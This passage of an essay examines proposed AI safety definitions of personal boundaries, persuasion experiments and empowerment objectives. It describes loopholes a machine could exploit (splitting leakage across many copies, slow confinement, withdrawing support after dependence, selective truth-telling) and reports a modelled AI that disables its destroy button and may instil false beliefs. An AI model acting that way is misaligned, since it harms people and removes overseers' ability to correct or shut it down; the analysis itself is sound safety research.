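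The acts may also come from different sources. A commenter under Lakin's earlier post imagines an AI system that adds a little toxic gas to the atmosphere, and then a billion such systems that together make the planet uninhabitable. Nozick saw that banning every contribution would be stricter than necessary, since some could go ahead without harm, and that choosing which to allow seems to require a central authority. For machines, such an authority might set a total limit on infiltration into each person and divide it among the systems that affect them. A separate limit for each machine would be much easier to evade. If ε is 0.01 bits, a developer could replace one machine with a thousand copies, each leaking 0.009 bits a step through a different route, and together they could put up to 9 bits a step into the same person.

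## Whether information through the senses counts

A limit on infiltration, however it is divided among machines, does not restrict what a person sees or hears. In the coin example from Critch's definition, with the side channel closed, each toss passes through the senses and the inside to the person's action, so the action always equals what the environment showed three steps earlier. Someone who chose which side of the coin to show would control everything the person did, yet infiltration would be zero.

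Infiltration counts only what E adds for an observer who already knows V, A and P. In this example V′ equals P and A′ equals V, so E has nothing to add. The same holds for people who don't simply copy what they see. As long as the environment reaches them only through the senses,

Pr(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E) = Pr(V′, A′ | V, A, P),

and infiltration is zero. This is true whatever produced P. It could be a sunset, a teacher, or a fraudster who chooses every word after studying the effect of the last one.

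One could instead count influence that comes through the senses. Each toss of the coin would then add a full bit, but ordinary sight would also count. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a woman looks out of the window each morning and takes an umbrella only if it is raining. The weather then determines one bit of her behaviour a day. This measure would count that bit as a loss of protection, so it would rate an unconscious person as the best protected.

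The fraudster, unlike the weather, would say something else if the woman reacted differently. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adjustment to identify agents. But a good teacher or doctor adjusts too, so choosing words for their effect isn't wrong in itself.

### What Lakin and Critch want to prevent

Lakin wants boundaries to protect people from manipulation as well as physical interference. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he writes that people protect their "mental integrity" by filtering the information that enters and leaves their minds, and that a person with an intact mental boundary is safe from manipulation. But *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration, and manipulating someone through speech does not cause infiltration.

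The second post also contains a possible solution. Lakin describes the skin as a physical boundary and a person's interpretation of what they perceive as an informational one. If the passive boundary included only what someone had consciously interpreted, an image that flashed by too fast to notice would affect the inside without appearing in P, and would count as infiltration. So would the smell of bread that makes a passer-by hungry without their knowing why. But a lie that someone hears, considers and believes is interpreted in the normal way, so it would still add no infiltration.

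Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, makes a similar demand of corrigible AI systems, which cooperate when their makers try to correct them. Such a system must not diminish people's autonomy to decide on corrections by "messing with" their perceptions, actions or thoughts. He credits Garrabrant with suggesting this requirement.

Critch's diagram rules out direct interference with thoughts and actions but lets the environment control perceptions, so whether a change to someone's perceptions is allowed depends only on whether it diminishes their autonomy. Critch says in the same post that approximate Markov blankets can express autonomy. The coin example suggests that blankets alone aren't enough, since the person in it has a perfect blanket but no control over what they do.

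Critch also doesn't want people to be closed to one another. He thinks letting someone change your preferences is a way of opening a boundary, and a profound kind of vulnerability. Beliefs have rules for when they should change, such as Bayes' theorem, but he knows of no comparable rules for preferences. In practice, he thinks both "slosh" between people in a fairly uncontrolled way, which helps hold society together because people who want similar things get along more easily. He hopes to learn from embryos, whose cells open channels to their neighbours and build a body together. The comparison hasn't yet produced a rule for when a person should let someone else change what they want.

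### Speech, noise and advertising

Dalrymple applied his piercing test to several cases of this kind in the comments under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*.

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speech that distracts someone | Probably not | It uses the normal flow of information through the senses |
| A sound that causes damage | Yes | It changes the inside in ways that a model of mental states describes badly |
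| An unprecedented superstimulus, which provokes a far stronger response than anything people normally encounter | Yes | It is outside the conditions in which the model of perception works |
| A bad trade that someone will accept because of another party's advertisement | Definitely not | It exploits a tendency that the trader did not corrupt |
| Showing someone the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect resembles that of typical human interactions |

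He sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. The important distinction is between influences that use the normal flow through the senses and those that use some other flow that the model of the person leaves out.

The piercing test improves on infiltration in some cases. If a flashing light gives a man an epileptic seizure, the light acts through his retina, so infiltration is zero. But a model of him as someone who perceives and then decides would fail badly during the seizure, so the light pierces his boundary. Persuasion usually causes no such failure. A man who believes a convincing lie and acts on it is behaving as a model of a normal person would predict.

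The ruling on the bad trade also creates a loophole. If one machine shows the advertisement and another offers the trade, the machine offering the trade definitely hasn't violated a boundary, and the one showing the advertisement only might have, even if the same company runs both.

Dalrymple acknowledges that this is a weak point of the boundaries concept. He says that existing patterns in advertising are "already pretty bad" and wants additional criteria to prevent psychological harm, including harm from superhuman persuasion. According to another reply in the thread, people who get distracted should usually become less distractible, because anyone who accepts whatever boundaries others declare is easy to exploit. The reply makes an exception for someone who blows an airhorn in another person's ear. This is reasonable advice among people of similar ability, but nobody can train themselves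 to withstand a mind that understands them much better than they understand themselves.

### Direct and indirect interference

Lawyers and philosophers have debated a similar distinction about brain implants and drugs. Ligthart (2025), *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, describes a version by the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. An indirect intervention is a stimulus that a person perceives through the senses and processes psychologically, even if they don't consciously notice it. A direct intervention, such as electrical stimulation, reaches the brain by another route. Direct interventions correspond closely to Critch's missing arrow from E to V′, and indirect ones to the permitted route through P.

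The usual argument for treating direct and indirect influences on the brain differently is that people have more control over what they perceive. Someone who hears a claim can question it, compare it with what they already know and reject it. They have less control over a subliminal message, and little or none over an electric current that changes their mood. But a subliminal message counts as indirect because it arrives through the senses, so if control is what matters, whether an influence is direct is only a rough guide to how much control people have. People also have limited control over their minds when nobody interferes. Ligthart cites Zohny and colleagues, who point out that thoughts and desires usually arise without anyone selecting them. They therefore think a right to mental integrity can't promise full control of one's mind, and more plausibly protects people from interference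 by others.

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed that the right to mental integrity should cover only direct interference that the person has not authorised and that causes harm. Ligthart objects that they don't explain why indirect interference should never count. He would instead treat directness and harm as factors in deciding whether an interference is justified. Existing law gives him some support, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied its protection of mental integrity to bullying at school, well-founded fear of physical abuse, and loss of reputation, none of which requires bypassing the senses. The court requires the effects to be "sufficiently adverse", whereas taking a cheek swab without valid consent is enough to infringe bodily integrity. A guardian could similarly forbid nearly all use of side channels, but forbid what comes through the senses only above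 a threshold of seriousness.

Bublitz and Merkel also go further than their distinction might suggest, since according to Ligthart they want to prohibit severe interference that works by "exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses", as well as interference that undermines mental control. Dalrymple's ruling on the bad trade allows such exploitation, provided the trader did not create the weakness. This leaves room for ordinary bargaining between two people, but it is much less suitable for a machine that could find a weakness in everyone it dealt with.

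The philosopher Neil Levy questions the distinction. His 2007 argument, as described in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, starts from the "extended mind" thesis that a person's mind can include things outside the brain. If it can, Levy argues, we should doubt that drugs and brain stimulation differ fundamentally from more traditional ways of altering mental states. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* opposes a strong version of this view and notes that brain stimulation relies on the idea that thinking happens in the brain, so it fits oddly with a theory that thinking also happens elsewhere.

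Another argument for parity is that ordinary methods can also bypass reasoning. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* gives two examples from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. An unfaithful man avoids situations that arouse his unwanted desires, and someone who feels too little for the world's poor sets up a television to stir their own sympathy. Both actions seem acceptable, but both people are acting on themselves, so the examples don't show that anyone else may do the same to them. Douglas has also written a book defending a right against interference with the mind, partly from cases of apparently wrongful influence and partly from self-ownership. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) describe such a right as covering only certain kinds of interference without consent, so anyone defending it still has to specify which kinds.

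If Levy is right, either brain stimulation deserves less suspicion or manipulative speech deserves more. The second conclusion is safer for someone designing a guardian, especially if people have less control over what they hear than those who distinguish speech from brain stimulation assume.

### How far conversation moves people

Experiments have begun to measure that control. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination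 of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes.

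| Persuader | Average change in opinion, points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human persuader. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

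All of this persuasion was text on a screen, so its infiltration would be zero under an ideal application of Critch's measure. The results also cast doubt on how well people control what they take in. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have given people less chance to evaluate its claims and think of counterarguments.

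These effects fall far short of mind control. The participants were volunteers in online studies, and the conversations concerned political opinions and small donations, not their marriages or their faith. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the effect of talking with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. But a machine that talked to someone every day could keep influencing them even if the effect of each conversation faded.

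### Limits on what a machine may say

Dalrymple's simplest remedy is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people. AI systems of about human ability, confined to a sandbox, would examine each proposed action and reject it if they could interpret it as a meaningful message. This would prevent long conversations like those in the experiments, but it would also block useful messages, such as a warning about a gas leak or an explanation of a medical diagnosis. The supervising systems might also miss a message they could not understand, or an influence that carried no message, such as a colour or rhythm that makes people compliant. A superhuman system could also comply with the ban and still spread views by funding the people who hold them.

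The ban also needs a definition of "superhuman". Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems are already more persuasive than expert humans in text, so a ban based on that skill would cover chatbots people use every day. If the ban applied only to AI that was superhuman at everything, it would take effect long after AI systems had become more persuasive than any living person.

Dalrymple also suggests adopting a criterion for deception proposed by a writer called Mariven. To apply it, a machine would have to model people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which Dalrymple says is certainly not completely accurate as science. Even a perfect ban on false statements would leave much room for persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's factual claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false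 claims. But when they told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. The number of factual claims an AI made, true or not, was the best predictor of persuasion.

A speaker can also mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Suppose there are ten pieces of evidence about a new medicine, of which five each double the odds that it works and five each halve them. A listener who starts at even odds and hears all ten stays at 50%. If the listener hears only the five favourable pieces, and takes them for a fair sample, they reach odds of 32 to 1, or about 97%. Daniel Filan suggested in a comment on Critch's post that people influence one another mainly through the topics they get each other to think about. Critch agreed that this might be the main pathway. He said that a group that enjoys discussing the evidence for a claim,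 and rarely mentions the evidence against it, will probably end up too confident in the claim.

A better criterion would therefore consider how accurate people's beliefs are after the conversation. Critch offers one way to express this. People plan with a simplified picture of the world, and he counts it as a kind of boundary violation if an AI system makes that picture stop working. Let w be the state of the world, Abstr the simplification, T the rule by which the world changes, and T′ the rule by which a person expects the picture to change. The picture works if

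T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w)),

which means that predicting from the picture gives about the same result as waiting to see what happens and then simplifying. A lie about which wire is live fails this condition as soon as an electrician touches the wrong one. But an honest scientific discovery can also upset someone's picture of the world, while a false friend who is never found out may upset nothing. And many of the questions in the persuasion experiments concerned what a government ought to do, where the listener's belief may have no fact to match.

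Dalrymple's rulings also imply a third limit, which is to allow only familiar kinds of input. One condition in the 2026 experiments came close to testing this. The AI normally replied within a second, in messages averaging 294 words, but in this condition the researchers made it write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds, much like a human debater. Its advantage over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. A limit on speed and length is also easy to check.

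However, the slower AI was still about as persuasive as those debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points. Con artists and demagogues also use familiar kinds of input. The standard would also shift. If most people spend years talking with machines that write 300 words in a second, such messages will become typical, and a guardian that judges messages by typical human experience will accept them.

### Cutting off the input

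Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, thinks that guarding side channels leaves most of the danger in place. Knowing that an attacker can take over your mind only through your senses, and not through some route you overlooked, "doesn't help very much." He adds that the harm may not need to pass through the senses in a recognisable form. A person who tries to understand a hostile environment builds a mental model of it. If that model is detailed enough to do some reasoning of its own, it could take over the mind from within, like a malicious program that someone pieced together from clues on their own computer.

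Against an ordinary human opponent, closing side channels is more useful than Nesov allows. Other people can record a conversation and examine it later, and the listener can walk away, whereas an implant that alters moods leaves less evidence and is harder to escape. These advantages shrink as the opponent gets better at persuasion, because a record is of little use if the people who read it are also persuaded, and people rarely walk away from someone they have come to trust.

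Nesov's solution is to live inside a "blind computation", a simulated world that contains only safe things and takes no input from outside, possibly until its inhabitants have grown up enough to handle it. He thinks that if a superintelligent environment doesn't already filter what reaches people, the only responsible course might be to stay blind for a very long time, because humans don't understand their minds well enough to rule out weaknesses. The blind computation still depends on the goodwill of the mind it is meant to keep out, because somebody outside has to keep the computer running. Nesov says that an environment without some kindness towards the people inside would not let the computation run at all.

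A machine's inputs are easier to restrict than a person's. A commenter under Lakin's other post describes how engineers might protect an AI component. They specify exactly which data it can receive, remove whatever it doesn't need, and check that the rest resembles the data they tested it on. The component must also stay the same between uses so that the tests remain valid. People change with every conversation, and few would accept a fixed list of what they could hear.

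Another commenter doubts that such repairs could ever be enough against a machine that wants to hurt someone, because people can fix only the gaps they think of, and the machine can think of others. The argument is strong if the machine is hostile and smarter than people, but a rule with gaps could still guide a well-meaning one.

### Prediction and privacy

Exfiltration, the measure of outward flow, has a similar gap. In *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Lakin compares a person's boundary to the permissions on a computer file. Only the person should be able to "read" their inner experience and "write" their actions. Exfiltration measures unauthorised reading, for example by a brain scanner. Inferring the same thoughts from years of public remarks causes no exfiltration, because those remarks are actions and the records of them are part of the environment.

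This kind of inference can make people much easier to influence. Suppose a company can send either of two messages asking for money. Half the population says yes to the first message 90% of the time and to the second 30% of the time, and the other half does the reverse. If the company can't tell which half someone belongs to, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it can tell from public posts with 90% accuracy, it succeeds 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time. The company has learned something private about each person and used it to change what they do. Yet exfiltration is zero because the choice of message depends only on the posts, and infiltration is zero because people read the message with their eyes.

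So far, the experiments have found smaller gains. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models personal information, such as participants' initial attitudes and the reasons for them, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. This added only 0.43 points to the average effect. They got larger gains by making predictions from the conversation itself. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points with open-source models, but only about 0.6 with the strongest commercial models. Nobody yet knows how much more a far better predictor could add.

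Good prediction also makes the measure of exfiltration less sensitive to real mind-reading. Exfiltration can't exceed the uncertainty that an observer who knows the environment still has about a person's thoughts. If a woman is privately thinking yes or no, each equally likely, and a scanner reads the answer perfectly, exfiltration is one bit when the environment gives no clue to her answer and zero when it fully reveals it.

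| Accuracy of the existing guess about her answer | Exfiltration caused by the scan, bits |
|---|---|
| 50%, no better than chance | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The brain scan is the same in every row, but it counts as less exfiltration the more information the machine already has about her. A limit on exfiltration would therefore restrict a stranger with a scanner more than a machine that had studied her all her life.

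Lakin draws a more radical conclusion in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. He thinks other agents are sovereign to an observer only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their inner state. If the observer had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, that person would no longer be sovereign to the observer, and the idea of a boundary would no longer apply. On this view, people would have the least protection from the minds best able to predict them. Critch's definition doesn't require that conclusion. A decision rule can describe how someone responds to the world even if others can predict the response, just as a man still chooses his dinner when his wife knows what he will order.

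Dalrymple suggests using boundaries to identify the human beings in the world, then treating them as players in a cooperative game. The AI would do this even if it modelled them so well that it would more naturally see them as "NPCs", video game characters who follow a script. He says he hasn't thought much about the idea. One advantage is that people would keep their standing however predictable they became. But a player whose every move the AI can foresee may still have very little influence over the outcome, so the rules would also have to limit how the AI uses its predictions.

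## Whether controlling a person's surroundings evades the protection

A person can lose influence over what happens without anyone reading, predicting or persuading them. Suppose a woman must leave a room by one of four doors, each leading to a different street. Her choice can send log₂ 4 = 2 bits into the surroundings. If a machine has quietly bolted three of the doors, her choice can send only log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

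Infiltration is zero in both cases, because the bolts are part of the environment and affect her only when she sees them or feels that a door won't open. Exfiltration is also zero, because her thoughts still affect the world only through her movements. Critch's two measures register only whether influence takes the proper route, so they don't capture how much difference her actions make outside her body.

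### Food, walls and withdrawal

In the comments under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple said that destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body would "almost surely not" pierce the boundary. A model of the body's inside would still predict how it behaves as it starves, because its shrinking reserves are part of that inside. Under the leakage test, the victim even looks better protected than before, because food entering the body counts as a crossing.

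Enclosing a house in concrete while someone is inside probably pierces the boundary. A model of a typical person includes the assumption that people can walk to nearby streets, and the concrete makes that assumption false. But Dalrymple adds that if someone is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete causes no additional prediction error.

A machine could therefore escape notice by confining people slowly. Suppose a man visits 1,024 places equally often, and a fixed model gives him a 99% chance of reaching whichever one he sets out for. Closing the route to one place adds about 0.006 bits to the model's average error per trip. If the tolerance is 0.01 bits for each act, the machine can close 1,023 routes, one at a time, without exceeding it. A limit on the total would detect this, provided nobody updates the model along the way. But even that limit would fail if the machine confined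 everyone at the same pace and the model described the typical person at the time.

A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes an AI that automates the whole economy and waits until people can no longer run it themselves. The AI then stops maintaining the systems that keep people alive, and they die. The commenter thinks this would count as respecting people's boundaries, although it would be an evil betrayal. The commenter is right if the baseline is that the AI takes no further action, because an AI that stops maintaining those systems matches that baseline.

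The reply in the thread is that a promise gives people something, because they make plans that depend on it. An AI that agreed to support people and then broke the agreement would therefore have stolen from them, and theft violates a boundary. This argument works if the AI made a promise with clear terms. But people could become just as dependent on a machine that promised nothing, if for years it was cheaper than doing the work themselves.

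### Harm that a person never learns about

Another commenter under Lakin's post on safety imagines that Bob wants to hurt Steve. Bob creates some minds that Steve would care about, hurts them and never tells Steve. Nothing inside Steve's boundary changes, so there is no infiltration and no prediction error. Bob also doesn't need to look inside Steve's mind to choose which minds to create, because he has known Steve for years and an AI could work it out from Bob's memories.

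Part of the problem disappears if the rule protects the victims themselves. If Bob tortured Steve's sister, he would violate her boundary, whatever Steve knew. But the minds in the example are new, and Dalrymple's phrase "existing sentient beings" could leave out minds created after the rule takes effect. A rule that covered new minds would forbid what Bob does to them, but it would still let him secretly destroy something that isn't a mind, such as a forest that Steve has spent his life trying to save. Philosophers disagree about whether a loss that someone never discovers makes their life go worse. A definition based on the flow of information can't count such a loss, so adopting it means taking a side without argument.

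Another commenter gives the simpler examples of killing someone's family or isolating them. Someone replied that this would probably hurt most people emotionally, but that the harm depends on their interpretations and beliefs, which could in principle change. This reasoning would be dangerous in a machine because it implies that grief should be remedied by changing how the bereaved person feels.

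### Extending the boundary to home and property

An obvious fix is to draw the boundary further out. Critch's examples of boundaries already include the fence around a family's yard, and Lakin suggests formalising property rights in the same way as bodily boundaries. If the boundary included a person's house and the path to the street, pouring concrete over them would cross it.

A reply to the question about food makes the same suggestion, but someone objects that their own food sources belong to a farmer. Destroying the crop would violate the farmer's boundary, not that of the person who starves, and if the machine bought the farm before destroying the crop, it would violate no one's boundary. The woman in the room has the same problem if the machine owns the building, since owners may normally bolt their own doors.

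Property can also be used to confine someone. Dominiak (2019), in *Must Right-Libertarians Embrace Easements by Necessity?*, quotes Nozick's example of someone who traps an enemy by buying all the land around him, so that he cannot leave without trespassing. Buying a right of way from his neighbours would not be enough, because "anyone can be surrounded by enemies who cast their nets widely enough." Nozick also did not want the theory to depend on the victim having a helicopter.

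The case is awkward for some libertarian definitions of freedom. As Dominiak explains, Murray Rothbard held that people are free when nobody invades their bodies or legitimate property. By that definition the surrounded man is free, just as the woman behind the bolted doors is safe if safety means zero infiltration. Frank van Dun calls it "absurd" to say that the neighbours respect the man's freedom when they have turned his land into a prison. G. A. Cohen objects more generally that Nozick defines justice by the absence of restrictions on freedom, and then defines freedom by the absence of rights violations. A theory of boundaries would be circular in the same way if it defined safety as the absence of crossings and then cited that absence to show that a confined person was safe.

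Libertarians have proposed several solutions. *Rothbard the Urbanist Part 3* (Market Urbanism, 2009) quotes Rothbard's, which is that everyone who bought a home would insist on a contract that guaranteed access. The post also predicts that "access insurance" would develop. Advance contracts are a reasonable protection against a greedy neighbour, but they are much weaker against a machine with superior intelligence, because the buyer would have to anticipate every route it might later close.

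Walter Block imagines someone who claims a bagel-shaped ring of land and leaves the hole unclaimed. Nobody else can reach the hole without trespassing, so the owner controls land he has never worked. Block would let him claim the ring only if he allows others to cross it. Kinsella (2007), in *The Blockean Proviso*, objects that this would give everyone a right to cross anyone's property whenever they needed to cross it to get where they wanted to go. He thinks the owners of the surrounding land are not at fault if others can't reach the land in the middle.

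Dominiak replies that denying the right of passage leads to a contradiction. If the owner has an absolute right to keep people off the ring, he in effect has a right to keep them off the hole, which by assumption belongs to nobody. Dominiak would also grant a right of passage to people whose own land has no exit, which Block resists. In *Libertarian easements revisited* (2021), Dominiak concludes that libertarians should adopt a less demanding interpretation of the claim that property rights are absolute.

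A right of passage is harder to apply when there are many owners. Kinsella (2025) describes a man with an acre in Kansas, surrounded by millions of plots, who wants to go to France. He needs to cross only a few thousand of them, but if every owner refuses, any route across their land seems arbitrary. Kinsella still thinks the law could easily deal with such cases. A guardian could choose the least disruptive route, but it would then be deciding whose property rights to override.

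Nozick answers with a proviso adapted from Locke, which forbids acquiring or holding property in a way that leaves others worse off than if it had stayed open to everyone's use. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes, and the owner of an island can't order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. By the same reasoning, the neighbours would have to let the surrounded man out. But Nozick also allows owners to compensate people for a loss, so the neighbours might be allowed to keep the man confined if they could make him comfortable enough to make up for his lost freedom.

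The proviso is also less helpful when the owner created what others need. Nozick thinks a researcher who invents a cure may refuse to sell it, since the refusal takes away nothing that people would otherwise have had. An AI that built the farms and power stations and then shut them down would have a similar excuse, unless people were worse off because they had lost the skills to manage without it.

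Critics have asked what happens if the proviso is too strict for anyone to satisfy. *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements* considers the view that people can have claims to natural resources only by acquiring them as property. On that view, if practically every acquisition fails the proviso, nobody has a claim against anyone else who uses those resources. A machine that reasoned this way could enter any garden without violating anyone's claim to it. The chapter proposes instead that people also have claims to a fair share, whether or not they have acquired anything. Either that principle or a right of passage would protect what people can reach and use, which a boundary around their possessions doesn't measure.

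### Guaranteeing supplies

Dalrymple accepts that the destroyed food case shows that prohibitions are not enough. He would add a handful of positive goals, such as clean water, sustenance and an atmosphere people can live in. A duty to supply food deals directly with starvation. It would also deal with the AI that stops running the economy, if the duty continued after the AI's other work ended.

But a well-run prison supplies water, food and air, so this repair would still let the machine lock people in. The machine could also take away anything not on the list, such as medicine, daylight or company. A longer list would help, but Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that it is difficult to compile the list of fundamental capabilities that a rival approach to AI ethics requires. The guarantees might also make people more dependent, because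 the more reliably the machine fed everyone, the fewer people would know how to farm.

### Requiring a hospitable environment

Another repair comes from *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where Critch calls an environment "sufficiently hospitable" if it allows his situation rule, which describes a person's surroundings, to stay accurate. A guardian could be required to keep each person's environment hospitable in this sense.

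The condition works fairly well for starvation and for the AI that stops. Over a long enough period, the person's death would make both the situation rule and the decision rule fail. But the condition doesn't identify who is responsible, because a drought and a sabotaged reservoir make the environment equally inhospitable.

An accurate situation rule does not prevent the doors from being bolted. The bolts are part of the present environment, so the rule predicts that a bolted door will stay shut when the woman pushes it. A prison with a strict timetable may well have a more accurate situation rule than a busy street, because fewer unpredictable things happen there. To exclude prisons, a designer would have to require a rule in which doors usually open and work usually produces food, which amounts to specifying how much effect a person's actions should have.

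### Measuring empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of that effect in 2005. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its actions can send into its own future surroundings:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the later state of the surroundings, and the maximum is taken over every way the agent might choose its actions. The maximum matters because people have habits. If the woman always leaves by the north door, the mutual information between her actual choices and the street where she ends up is zero, although she could send 2 bits. If the measure used only her actual choices, a machine could bolt the other three doors without lowering it.

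Empowerment also handles slow confinement better than the piercing test does. Closing the first of the four doors reduces her empowerment by log₂ 4 − log₂ 3, or about 0.42 bits. The second closure reduces it by 0.58 bits and the third by a whole bit. The total loss is 2 bits however slowly the machine proceeds, and the later closures count most, when she has the fewest options left. Empowerment would also reflect starvation if it were calculated over a long enough period, because a dead person has no empowerment.

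Heitzig and Potham object that the number of bits flowing from actions to outcomes is hard to relate to whether people can achieve what they want. They measure power by the goals that a person could attain:

power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Each C is the probability that the person would attain one possible goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form from a set of axioms. One axiom, that reliable options are worth more than unreliable ones, requires an exponent above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice. The AI needs a model of how people would pursue each possible goal, but it doesn't need information about which goal anyone actually has.

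The table applies the measures to the woman's exits, counting each place she might reach as a possible goal and leaving out delay and her own mistakes.

| Exits | Infiltration, bits | Empowerment, bits | Heitzig and Potham's power, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors to four streets | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One door, the other three bolted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four doors into a tunnel that comes out on one of the four streets at random | 0 | 0 | −2 |
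| Three doors to streets and two to broom cupboards | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In the tunnel, she could still end up on any of the four streets, but she can't choose which. A measure that counted only the places she might reach would therefore show no loss. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the tunnel is worse than a single door, because she can't rely on where she will come out.

The last row shows that both measures ignore how much a person cares about each goal. Suppose the machine bolts the door to the street where her daughter goes to school and opens two cupboards. Her score rises from 2 bits to log₂ 5, about 2.3, although most people would say she had lost more than she gained. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort their measure, for example if it divides some goals into many more variations than others. A machine that wrote the list could make almost any change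 look like an improvement. Weighting the goals by how much people care about them would solve this problem, but it would bring back the preferences that Critch wanted to avoid.

### An AI that aims to give people power

Some researchers want AI systems to aim to increase human power, not just avoid reducing it. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham put a simulated robot in a small grid with a person who wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted. Its objective was to increase the person's power to reach any open square. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

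The experiment shows that a machine can help someone without information about what they want, at least in a tiny world where every square counts as a possible goal. It is especially encouraging that the robot moved out of the way, because nobody had specified that it was an obstacle.

The objective also discourages giving people too many options. A machine that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people make more mistakes when they have more options, so the best number is limited. If someone is 20 times as likely to press the button they want as any particular other button, the best number of buttons is about 19.

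Heitzig and Potham suggest preventing dependence by making the AI plan as if it might break down at any step, or even turn against people. This would give it a reason to keep people able to run their own farms and power stations. It protects against sudden withdrawal better than a promise would, because it applies before people have become helpless.

But an AI that treats its own absence as a loss of human power also has a reason to stay switched on. People would be protected from the AI abandoning them, but they might be unable to get rid of it. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. For most settings of the model, the AI disables the destroy button, since being destroyed would permanently end its help. In one calculation, the person has about 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI leaves the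 pause button working only if the chance of someone pausing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

The objective can also conflict with protection from deception. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs helped everyone attain more of their goals. They suggest a penalty to discourage this.

### Empowering one person at the expense of another

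Helping one person often reduces what someone else can do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on a five-by-five grid where boxes and walls blocked some squares. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

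| What the assistant could do | Layouts where the bystander lost power: assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander lost power: assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

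No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. One stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner behind a box because the user never needed to go there. The researchers think that assistants trained to infer the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, and that freezing the bystander removed that interference.

Only freezing acts on the bystander directly. The other assistants blocked the way or left it blocked, which causes no infiltration, so the gap in Critch's measure also arises outside far-fetched examples involving concrete. The percentages are less informative about how much harm the assistants did, since any decrease in empowerment counted, however small. Yang and colleagues also leave the maximum out of their definition of empowerment, so it depends on what the bystander tends to do.

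In a further test, the researchers trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's power, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers gave the two people equal weight but say there is no correct answer about whom to put first. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each one could do.

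Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives extra weight to those who have least. The number ξ sets how strongly it favours them, and the 2025 paper uses ξ = 1. In a simple world where everyone can reliably carry out any of their options, the machine then tries to reduce the sum of 1 divided by each person's number of options.

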